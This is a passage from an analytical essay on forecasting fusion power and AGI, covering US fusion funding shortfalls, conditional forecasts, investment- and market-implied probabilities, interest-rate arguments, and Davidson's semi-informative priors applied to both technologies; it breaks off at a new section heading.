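US fusion budgets fell well short of Paths II and III. From 1978 to 1986 they totalled about $2.5 billion in 1978 dollars, according to *Data for Figures* from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Path II called for about $3.4 billion over those years and Path III for about $5.5 billion. In 1986 the government spent $181 million, while Path III called for $794 million. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), signed by the heads of several US fusion laboratories, used ERDA's estimates to put the total cost of reaching a demonstration plant at about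 $36 billion in 1990 dollars. The country had spent about $11 billion of that since the programme began.

Most of the money would have gone to a sequence of machines, each supplying the knowledge for the next. The United States built only one of the major machines in its sequence, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. (A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel with magnets.) It never built the ignition test reactor, experimental power reactor and demonstration plant that were meant to follow. It would be odd to say ERDA's forecast for 1998 failed in the ordinary way, since the government never carried out the plan it described.

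### How much the missing money excuses

The popular version of this argument overstates what ERDA's planners said. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) writes that they offered fusion in 15 to 30 years, depending on funding, alongside a reference budget labelled "fusion never", and that actual US funding was lower than even that budget. ERDA said only that a practical system "might never be built" at the pace of the lowest path, and it named physics and engineering results as conditions along with funding.

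On the plan's Path III, a fully funded programme could open a tokamak demonstration plant in 1995 if the physics went well, in 1998 in the reference case, or in 2005 if the physics went badly. A poor enough result in the assessment planned for 1979 would have led to a reassessment, and the plan gave no date for a plant in that case. So even a fully funded programme could have missed 2000 without contradicting the plan.

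Spending outside the United States further weakens the excuse that nobody paid for fusion, which fits American spending better than the world's. In 1976 the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion research effort. OTA's data also give Japanese and European budgets for 1980 to 1986. When these are converted with the US price index, the three programmes together spent roughly $4.3 billion in 1978 dollars over those seven years, about 90% of the spending Path III called for in the United States alone and about 50% more than Path II. Exchange rates make this comparison rough. The money also bought less progress than the total suggests, because the three programmes built similar large tokamaks side by side, where ERDA had wanted a succession of more advanced ones.

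Machines that governments did fund also fell short of forecasts. The *Executive Summary* of *Starpower* (1987), an OTA assessment for Congress, predicted that existing experiments would reach breakeven, a gain of 1, by 1990. According to *50 Years of Fusion Research*, the best result from that generation of large tokamaks was a gain of about 0.65, at the Joint European Torus in 1997. Tight budgets may explain some of the delay in America, where the programme couldn't afford to complete and run all its facilities, but they explain less of it in Europe.

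Later projects had the same trouble. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, reports that the National Ignition Facility was due to open in 2003 for $1 billion but cost at least $4 billion. Its managers aimed for ignition in 2010 and then in 2012, but did not achieve it until December 2022. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, was originally due to begin full fusion operation in 2023. By 2017 that date had moved to 2035, and the estimated cost had quadrupled. Both projects received far more money than their planners first asked for and were still about a decade late. That suggests a fully funded ERDA programme would also have run late, though perhaps not by thirty years.

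### "By 2000 if funded" and "by 2000"

A forecast of fusion power "by 2000 if funded" gives a conditional probability, whereas "by 2000" gives the chance of the plant whatever the government does. The two are connected by

P(plant) = P(plant if funded) × P(funded) + P(plant if not funded) × P(not funded)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster in 1976 gave a fusion programme a 60% chance of opening a plant by 2000 if it was funded and a 1% chance if it was not, and put the chance of funding at 10%. The overall chance of a plant by 2000 is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 7%. The forecaster could honestly tell a congressional committee that the programme would probably succeed by 2000 if Congress paid for it, and also tell a friend that there would almost certainly be no plant by then.

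The two forecasts also need different grading. ERDA's forecast was "by 2000 if funded", and the money never arrived. Missing the date therefore counts neither for nor against it, because nobody found out whether the money would have been enough. A forecaster who said only "by 2000" was wrong, because that prediction depended on Congress as well as on physics.

ERDA's planners wrote that they needed several plans because others would decide on the need for fusion, its priority and its funding. Other people tend to leave out this condition when they repeat the date, as the review did when it used Dean's 2025 as a data point.

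After 1976, planners kept making forecasts that depended on funding, and the funding kept falling short. The 1990 laboratory plan gave a date of 2020, conditional on budgets of about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. The advisory panel that chose 2025 wanted $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year, down from $365 million the year before. In *Reflections on Fusion's History*, Conn (1999) found that the major rises and falls in support had always followed outside events, often global ones, and that scientific achievement alone had never produced a lasting increase. A forecaster in the 1990s who wanted an unconditional date could therefore have taken this poor funding record into account.

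In 1995 the physicist John Holdren chaired a presidential panel on fusion. The American Institute of Physics reported that the panel considered a demonstration plant by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040 reasonable goals if the necessary funds were available. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated 2026), Holdren bets against any successful commercial reactor before 2050. He could have held both opinions in 1995 without contradiction, because the panel's goals depended on funding.

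## The chance of commercial fusion implied by investment and prediction markets

People who invest in fusion are implicitly forecasting its success, because they lose their money if no plant becomes profitable. In *Is Fusion Too Late?*, Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) estimated from the amounts invested that investors gave commercial fusion by 2035 a chance below 20% in most of the scenarios they modelled. MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research published the working paper, and its lead author works for Marvel Fusion, a German fusion company.

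### From savings to a probability

The method compares what fusion would be worth with what people are spending on it. To estimate the value, Spitzer and colleagues used an open-source computer model of Europe's energy system. The model splits Europe into 39 regions and covers 2030 to 2100 in ten-year steps. At each step it finds the cheapest mix of power stations, storage and grids that meets demand within a limit on carbon emissions. Spitzer and colleagues ran the model without fusion, and with fusion arriving in 2035 or 2050 at a low, medium or high construction cost. The value of fusion is the difference in total cost between the runs with and without it.

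In the medium case, a fusion plant costs about €5,400 per kilowatt of capacity. If such plants arrive in 2035 and nothing limits how fast companies can build them, Europe saves about €253 billion by 2100, in 2020 prices and after discounting. The savings come mainly from batteries and other storage that Europe no longer needs, while generating electricity becomes more expensive.

Spitzer and colleagues then assume that investors break even on average:

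investment = p × (value if fusion succeeds) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails)

Assuming failure is worth nothing, the implied probability of success is the investment divided by the value of success. Investment from 2010 to 2035 is estimated at €42 billion and the savings from success at €253 billion, which gives a probability of about 17%. With a low construction cost of about €3,700 per kilowatt, the savings rise to almost €2 trillion and the implied probability falls to about 2%.

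So cutting the construction cost by a third divides the implied probability by about eight. If investors came to expect cheaper fusion plants but invested no more, they would appear to have become more pessimistic about success.

The 17% estimate also depends heavily on its inputs. Most of the €42 billion is projected from recent growth, and the running total for 2025 is only about €18 billion, which would give 7%. Spitzer and colleagues write that discounting at 5% a year instead of 2% can halve the savings. Halving €253 billion while keeping the investment the same gives 33%, so the medium case seems to stay below 20% only at the lower rate. It is also unclear how much private money the total includes. One passage describes scaling the world's private investment down to 14%, Europe's share of electricity demand, while another describes the total as including private investment "globally".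 If it includes all of that money, 17% is too high for a calculation that counts only European savings.

For fusion arriving in 2050, the implied probability is close to 100% in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that investors expect success by 2050 at the latest. A simpler explanation is that the payoff is much smaller, because the savings start later and are discounted more. A 17% chance by 2035 and, say, a 95% chance by 2050 would require an annual hazard of about 17% in every year between, which hardly anyone believes about fusion. The same investment also covers both possibilities, so it cannot determine a separate probability for each.

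### What the investors are paying for

The weakest part of the method is the assumption that investors break even. A farmer who spends €1,000 on seed for a harvest worth €10,000 does not think the harvest has only a 10% chance of succeeding. Investors stop when the next euro no longer earns enough, which can happen long before total spending reaches the total expected value, since there may be only so many good fusion teams to fund. Investors could therefore be far more confident than the ratio implies.

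The implied probability is also higher because the €253 billion would go to everyone who pays for energy in Europe, and fusion companies would keep only part of it. If they kept a quarter, the implied probability would be 66%. If they kept less than about a sixth, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

Second, private investors discount the future heavily. Spitzer and colleagues assume that private investors require a return of 17% a year, but apply that rate to the investments and not to the savings. A euro saved in 2060 is worth about 55 cents in 2030 at a 2% discount rate, but less than one cent at 17%. Private investors who discounted the savings at 17% would need a much higher chance of success to justify the same spending.

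The value of fusion also depends on its competition. Columbia Engineering's *Betting on Fusion* names advanced fission, hydrogen, and natural gas with carbon capture as fusion's real competitors. In the European model, such plants are too expensive to be used much, even without fusion. If one of them became cheap, fusion would save less, and the implied probability would rise again.

Several other considerations push it down:

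- **Side products.** If sales of magnets, lasers and the like still left €10 billion of value after failure, the medium case would give (42 − 10)/(253 − 10), or about 13%.
- **Public money.** Governments also fund fusion for the sake of science, jobs and international cooperation. Money spent for those reasons shouldn't count as a bet on commercial success.
- **The option to stop.** Nobody has to commit the whole €42 billion now. Investors can pay for the next experiment and leave if it fails, so a smaller chance of eventual success can justify what they have spent so far.
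- **Sales outside Europe.** Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier study with a median estimate of $2.2 trillion for the global savings. According to Science|Business, fusion companies had raised €13 billion by the end of 2025, which is less than 1% of that.

Reasonable changes to the inputs can therefore move the estimate anywhere from under 1% to over 100%. News also changes it very little. In August 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1 billion, which World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes as the largest fusion funding round since 2021. Even counting the whole sum as European would add less than half a percentage point to the 17%. Spitzer and colleagues warn against reading their figure as a measure of technical feasibility.

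A company's share price would be better evidence than total spending, because it is what investors paid for a share of the company's future profits. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion, an American fusion company, reached a valuation of $15.5 billion. The chance of success this implies depends on what Helion would be worth if it succeeded, which nobody knows. If failure would leave the company worthless, the valuation implies a 10% chance if success would make it worth $155 billion in today's money, but only 1% if success would make it worth $1.55 trillion.

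Contracts to buy fusion power are even weaker evidence. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes technology companies signing such contracts years before any commercial machine has delivered electricity. A customer who pays only for delivered electricity can sign without much confidence that the supplier will deliver any.

### Forecasts of the milestones themselves

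Forecasting sites avoid most of these problems by asking about the event itself. Metaculus has questions on several fusion milestones besides Mati_Roy's ignition question, and in autumn 2025 its forecasters were very unsure about them. The middle half of their forecast for fusion supplying 0.1% of the world's primary energy ran from August 2040 to May 2062. The same range for a private fusion company's first profitable year ran from September 2036 to July 2061. By November, the median on Metaculus' *When will a private fusion company first report a yearly profit?* (2020) had slipped by nine months to July 2047.

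Two Metaculus forecasts do not fit together very well. Forecasters gave about a 25% chance that fusion would supply 0.1% of the world's primary energy by August 2040, which would take between eight and twenty-odd large power stations, depending on how one converts electricity into primary energy. But their median date for a wall-plug gain of 1, a much easier milestone, was October 2043, so they gave it less than a 50% chance by August 2040. Together, the forecasts imply that if any machine reaches that gain by August 2040, there is a more than 50% chance that companies will also have built a fleet of power stations by then. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the mismatch.

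Traders on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, were more optimistic. In April 2025, they gave a 71% chance on *Will we get fusion reactors before 2040?*, which requires a machine that makes enough electricity to run itself. Metaculus forecasters gave a lower probability to a wall-plug gain of 1, which is easier to achieve. The Manifold traders also gave the same event a 70% chance before 2041, which is incoherent because a later deadline can't make it less likely.

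In August 2025, traders on another Manifold question, *When will the first commercially viable nuclear fusion power plant be built?*, put a 60% chance on dates before 2035. The rules require only that someone build the first commercial plant, not that it make money. Manifold traders gave much lower odds of fusion making a real difference to energy supply, with a 19% chance in April 2025 on *Will fusion provide >2% of US electrical power before 2050?*

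Metaculus forecasters expected fusion to provide more than 10% of the world's primary energy only around 2075 (*When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?*, 2022). In January 2025, forecasters on the site gave only a 12% chance that fusion would reach that share within five years of AGI (*By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%*, 2024).

Solflare's *When will nuclear fusion be achieved?* has the least useful prices because its rules don't define "achieved". Its sources for settling the question even include an irrelevant one, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. In June 2026 it showed 32% before 2030, 49% before 2035 and 53% before 2040. These prices imply an annual hazard of about 10% until 2030, under 6% for the next five years and under 2% for the five after that. This pattern is hard to explain with any view of fusion research. Traders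 may be betting on whether somebody will count an experiment in the next few years as fusion "achieved".

Prices for such distant events can also stay wrong for a long time. Someone who thought the true chance before 2040 was 40% could buy the "no" side for 47 cents and expect to get 60 cents back. That is a return of about 1.8% a year over thirteen and a half years, before any interest on the stake, which gives them little reason to make the trade.

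| Milestone | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion "achieved", undefined | 49% before 2035 | Solflare, June 2026 |
| Scientific gain of 5 | 50% by July 2037 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 |
| Wall-plug gain of 1 | 50% by October 2043 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 |
| Machine that makes enough electricity to run itself | 71% before 2040 | Manifold, April 2025 |
| First commercial power station built | 60% before 2035 | Manifold, August 2025 |
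| First yearly profit of a private fusion company | 50% by July 2047 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| 0.1% of the world's primary energy | 50% by July 2051 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 |
| More than 2% of US electricity | 19% before 2050 | Manifold, April 2025 |
| More than 10% of the world's primary energy | 50% by 2075 | Metaculus, August 2025 |

Fusion companies give earlier dates for their own plants. The *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025), from the Fusion Industry Association, lists Helion's first power plant as expected online by 2028. Almost every other developer has aimed for the 2030s at the earliest, according to Neuhauser. By contrast, the German economic research institute DIW (2026) cites its own 2025 report, in which it did not expect fusion power in the foreseeable future.

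In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave Helion an 18% chance of delivering 50 MW of fusion-generated electricity to Microsoft before 2029. That summer, Helion's public affairs director told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW in 2028.

### What the next results should change

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak that should start up in 2027 but will not supply the grid, according to Fortune (2026). SPARC's first important test is whether it can reach a scientific gain above 1. The company's head of plasma physics told Shankland that the design has "some margin" to do so.

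Because many people expect SPARC to succeed, success should change their forecasts less than failure would. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a demonstration plant by 2045, and thinks SPARC has an 85% chance of passing a gain of 1 by 2030 if that plant will be built on time and a 60% chance if it won't. Success should then raise the 50% to about 59%, while failure should lower it to about 27%. Even after a success, the forecaster would know little more about the cost of a power station.

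Many physicists expect Helion to fail, so forecasters should move their dates much earlier if Polaris, its current prototype, clearly produced more electricity than it used. Most of them would have little to change if it didn't. Neuhauser reports on two papers from 2026 that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel's ions could stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest and can do so before the ions cool.

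Helion expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It did not, and Manifold's market *Will Helion's Polaris fusion reactor produce net electricity by Jan 1st, 2025?* resolved "no". The company has since lowered the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet that goal while using far more electricity than it makes, so meeting it should hardly affect a forecast of commercial power.

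Helion is also building its first power plant, Orion, in Washington State. World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that Helion received two state licences for the plant in June 2026. The licences remove a legal obstacle but provide no evidence about the physics. Helion now promises undefined "initial operations" in 2028 and full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030. If Orion sends electricity to the grid while drawing more than it sends, some people will probably call it the first fusion power plant, so forecasters should decide now whether they would agree.

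ITER will provide evidence much later. Workers installed the seventh of its nine main modules in November 2026, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research begins in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its full fusion power, begins in 2039. Progress on assembly should make a forecaster slightly more confident in those dates, but it provides almost no evidence about whether private companies will produce fusion power first.

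The National Ignition Facility has already passed a scientific gain of 4, but a laser power plant probably needs a gain of 100 or more. A new record of 5 or 6 should barely change a forecast of commercial power, while a jump to 30 would matter much more, especially for companies that use lasers.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made a similar argument about AI, using interest rates instead of investment. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. These rates were low, so the economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

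A bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years illustrates the reasoning. An extra dollar will be worth very little to its owner if AI has made everyone enormously rich by then, and nothing if AI has killed everyone. People who expect either outcome should pay less for the bond today, and a lower bond price means a higher interest rate.

In a simplified version, a probability p that the dollar turns out to be worthless lowers the bond's price by the fraction p. This raises the yearly interest rate by about

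−ln(1 − p) / 30

A 10% chance of transformative AI adds about 0.35 percentage points to the annual real interest rate, and a 50% chance adds about 2.3. An economist who knew that the rate was exactly one point higher because of AI could infer a probability of 26%. But government borrowing, ageing populations and many other things also affect the rate, so a very low rate is some evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI is near, but economists can't use it to tell a 5% chance from a 15% one.

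This method has a clear advantage over the one for fusion because it uses bond prices, which are set by real trades, and doesn't require estimating how much of AI's value its developers will keep.

The main objection is that bond investors may be wrong about AI, and that better-informed people have little reason to bet against them. Someone who bets on higher rates and waits thirty years would collect the winnings when everyone is rich or dead, so the money would be of little use. The bet is worthwhile only if other investors change their minds well before then. Another objection is that AI might enrich only some people. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down.

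In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release, instead of rising as expected, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, that would mean investors began to expect less growth, or to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

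## Estimates based only on how long a technology has been tried

One way to estimate the probability that a technology will be built is to use only two facts: how long people have been trying to build it, and that they haven't yet succeeded. This is much simpler than using bond yields or prediction markets, which combine the opinions of many people, some of whom know very little about the technology. Davidson (2021) worked the method out in detail for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

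### Laplace's rule of succession

The method goes back to a puzzle by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by attempts gives 100%, which is far too confident if we have seen only three sunrises. For a technology that nobody has built, the same division gives 0%, no matter how briefly people have tried.

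Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that a person with no information should consider all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let each year of research be a trial. For a known p, the chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m failed years in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that n years already have. Subtracting that from one leaves the chance of success within the next m years:

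m / (n + m + 1)

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, to 2020. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years, up to the end of 2036, is then 16/81, or about 20%.

The formula reaches 50% when m equals n + 1, so the median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent. This almost exactly matches Turchi's version of the fusion joke, in which fusion is a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time". A forecaster who knew only the age of the field would also have kept postponing the date, but would have given each date even odds rather than promising it.

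The rule is far too optimistic at the start of a field. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, 91% within ten years and 98% within fifty. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 had good grounds to be 98% sure of AGI by 2006. This excess optimism carries over into later estimates, because only past failures lower them. The rule leaves out the prior knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

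The estimate also depends on the length of each trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

### Four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials with an unknown, constant chance of success, but let the forecaster choose four things that the simple rule fixes:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
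- The number of virtual successes controls how slowly the forecaster abandons that starting figure as failures pile up. The name comes from treating the starting belief as a record of imaginary trials. Laplace's rule amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.
- The start date determines how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or an amount of research or computation.

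With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Setting N to 300 lowers that chance to 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much a century of failure should lower the estimated chance of success. If that chance starts at 1/100 a year, a hundred years of failure lower it to 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one and 1/110 with ten. Davidson found the first drop far too large and the last too small, and settled on a range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes.

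The choice between 0.5 and 1 matters more over long periods. Davidson notes that using 0.5 changes the rule of thumb from "expect to wait as long again" to "expect to wait twice as long again". That doubled figure is one divided by the current annual chance, but the annual chance keeps falling, so the median wait is about three times the elapsed time.

The start date matters less than one might expect. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut it to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. Davidson weighted the years by the pace of technological progress, which reduced the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to 139 trials and gave a chance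 of about 3%.

### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the answer most but cannot be measured directly, so Davidson used four reference classes as a rough guide to its value.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; about 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | most |
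| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so the cautious figure for this class, 1/300, gives only a 25% chance of success in the first century. The figure for transformative developments assumes that history contains two of them. The class of technologies under development in 2020 guards against absurd results, since a method that gave every ambitious project a high chance of success would predict implausibly many breakthroughs in the next decade. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

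Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and wrote that reasonable people could draw estimates from any of these classes that differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's guide to the report mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI by 1980.

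### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A year of work by ten thousand people should count for more than a year of work by ten, so Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Each 1% increase takes more work than the one before, which allows for ideas getting harder to find.

This version needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson set it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. A field growing that fast gets through about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials in each calendar year, so the 64 failed years count as roughly 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

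40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Faster growth means more past failures and more future chances to succeed. The extra chances matter more here, because someone who starts with a probability of 1/300 doesn't find the extra failures very surprising.

Davidson's other version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. That amount had grown enormously by 2020, mostly because computation had become about a hundred billion times cheaper since 1956. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson had to estimate how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort on AI had roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling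 of research seemed to be worth about five doublings of computation.

Davidson also tried basing the estimate on the computation in a human brain and in evolution, which other forecasters developed much further. Averaging these variants gave a central estimate of 15% by 2036, with a range of 2–25%.

The computation version also needs a forecast of spending. In Davidson's scenarios, the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million (conservative) or $100 billion (aggressive). In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so developers had passed the conservative figure 13 years early.

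### The results in 2021

For the final estimate, Davidson gave starting weights of 30% each to the versions based on years, researchers and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights according to how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. If one version had given a 50% chance of no AGI by then and another had given 25%, the first version's weight would double relative to the second's.

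| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns each combine several pessimistic or optimistic choices, including different weights and start dates. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and considered only the first significant digit of each result meaningful.

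Repeating the main calculations gives the same results. However, an appendix table of how long AGI might take gives a 0.02% chance that it takes more than 150,000 years, which is too small. The formula gives 299/150,299, or 0.2%. The other three entries in that column are also about ten times too small. These errors don't affect the estimates for 2036 or 2100.

The 8% estimate is now out of date even by its own method. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, mainly because fewer years would be left in the forecast period. Davidson also excluded evidence about what AI systems could do, and meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted for it.

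### Objections and replies

A reader of Epoch AI's guide objected that a "first trial" can't be clearly defined or given a sensible probability, and called the whole starting estimate "useless". Davidson addresses the choice of time unit by setting the trial's length and probability together. A forecaster might give a field a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years, then pick the monthly or yearly probability that produces that figure. The length of a trial then makes almost no difference. The forecaster can also drop trials altogether and treat the formula as an estimate of how much total effort AGI will take. Neither approach settles whether to measure effort in years, researchers or computation, for which the central estimates are 4%, 8% and 15% respectively.

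Another objection is that AGI may need several breakthroughs, so early success was never possible. Davidson modelled this by requiring a number of independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The annual chance of success then starts close to zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because the total for the century is fixed, so a lower chance in the early years means a higher chance later.

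That reply assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson also calculated the odds for a forecaster who does know, using Laplace's generous starting figure of one half for each achievement. With one achievement missing since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is below 1%. Someone who was confident in 2021 that three unrelated problems remained could reasonably have given a much lower number than 8%. Davidson considered it aggressive to assume the problems are independent, because it means that even if 997 problems had been easy to solve, that would be no reason to expect the last three to be easy.

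The hardest objection to answer is that the first-trial probability is a guess. Davidson agreed that it was highly subjective and published a tool so that readers could enter their own. His defence is that some guesses have implausible consequences. With a figure above 1/20, for instance, the failure so far would be so surprising that a forecaster who initially allowed even a modest chance that AGI is impossible would now have to consider impossibility quite likely. A figure below 1/3,000 would give a serious research field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central goal in a hundred years. The range between these figures is still wide. Davidson suggested testing the method's calibration on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work.

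### The same sum for AI and fusion

Nothing in the yearly formula is specific to AI. The US government began funding fusion research at Princeton in 1951, so fusion has had 75 failed years by 2026, and AI has had 70 since Dartmouth. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next fifty years is

50 / (300 + 70 + 50 − 1) = 50/419 ≈ 12%

and the chance of fusion power is

50 / (300 + 75 + 50 − 1) = 50/424 ≈ 12%

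| First-trial probability | AGI within 50 years | Fusion power within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 41% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 30% | 29% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 22% |
| 1/300 | 12% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 4% | 4% |

The estimates for AI and fusion differ by only about a percentage point, while the choice of first-trial probability changes them by a factor of ten. A forecaster could assign the two technologies different first-trial probabilities, but the reference classes give little reason to. Both are ambitious goals of serious research fields, and the class of transformative developments would, if anything, give fusion the higher probability, because AGI would change society more and such large changes are rare.

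Someone who expected fusion to be hard should count 75 years of failure only slightly against it. In this calculation, those years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/375. Davidson argued similarly that a very low estimate for AGI has to come mostly from an initial belief that it would take many centuries, and only slightly from the failures so far.

The formula also does not distinguish between a demonstration plant and a commercial one, since researchers have wanted both from the beginning. People who use other evidence often make that distinction. Crooked Timber's *Five technological achievements! (That we won’t see any time soon.)* (2025) expresses mild optimism about continuous fusion reactions and says they could come within ten years. It also predicts that no commercial fusion reactor in 2050 will sell electricity for three times the price or less of the most expensive alternative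 among coal, gas, wind, solar and hydro.

Counting effort instead of years separates the technologies somewhat. Suppose AI research grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% after that, as Davidson assumed, and the number of fusion researchers has always been and will stay the same. The researcher version then gives AGI about a 15% chance in the next fifty years and fusion about 3%. Fusion's workforce has not been constant, so the 3% is only an illustration. AGI's estimate is higher because a growing field needs only a few years to add much to its total effort, which takes decades in a field that stopped growing long ago.

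### Evidence that separates them

Davidson advised against relying on this method when one can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Fusion progress can be measured this way because physicists know roughly what they must achieve. The Institute for Progress describes the basic challenge as keeping the fuel hot and dense for long enough, and researchers can measure temperature, density and time in every experiment. In notes for the Belfer Center, Holdren adds that a practical reactor must run near full power for much of the time, while the Joint European Torus managed only brief bursts. The reactor must also survive neutrons that weaken most structural materials and make most metals intensely radioactive, and replacing damaged parts too often could make the plant uneconomic.

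AGI has no agreed endpoint of this kind, but people can test what AI systems do and how quickly they improve. In 2021 Davidson listed writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research among the tasks on which AI was not close to human performance. AI systems now do a substantial amount of research. That is strong evidence that AGI is nearer, but the elapsed-time formula leaves it out and counts the five years since 2021 only as five more failures.

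Turchi identified another difference, how quickly engineers can test a design and try again. People used to joke that electric rocket propulsion was always thirty years away too, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi credited frequent tests with short turnarounds, which gave engineers a measure of progress other than the field's age. He feared that fusion machines were too big and expensive to test this way, though cheaper designs from start-ups might help. AI developers can train and test a new model in months, whereas ITER will have taken decades to build before its first experiment.

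Evidence of this sort has raised both estimates, but much more for AI than for fusion. In 2021, when Davidson's method gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, Karnofsky used that report and other evidence to give transformative AI about a two-thirds chance. By late 2026, many forecasters expect AGI within a few years, and many of those who expect a longer wait put it a decade or two away. Forecasts for fusion are also well above 12%, since Metaculus forecasters' median date for fusion supplying 0.1% of the world's energy was 2051.

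The two forecasts may also depend on each other, which separate calculations ignore. MishTalk reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the BBC that with AI's help fusion would be on the grid in "eight to 15 years". Estimated only from the age of the field, the chance within 15 years is 15/389, or about 4%.

### The 2021 argument that AGI was at least as far away as fusion

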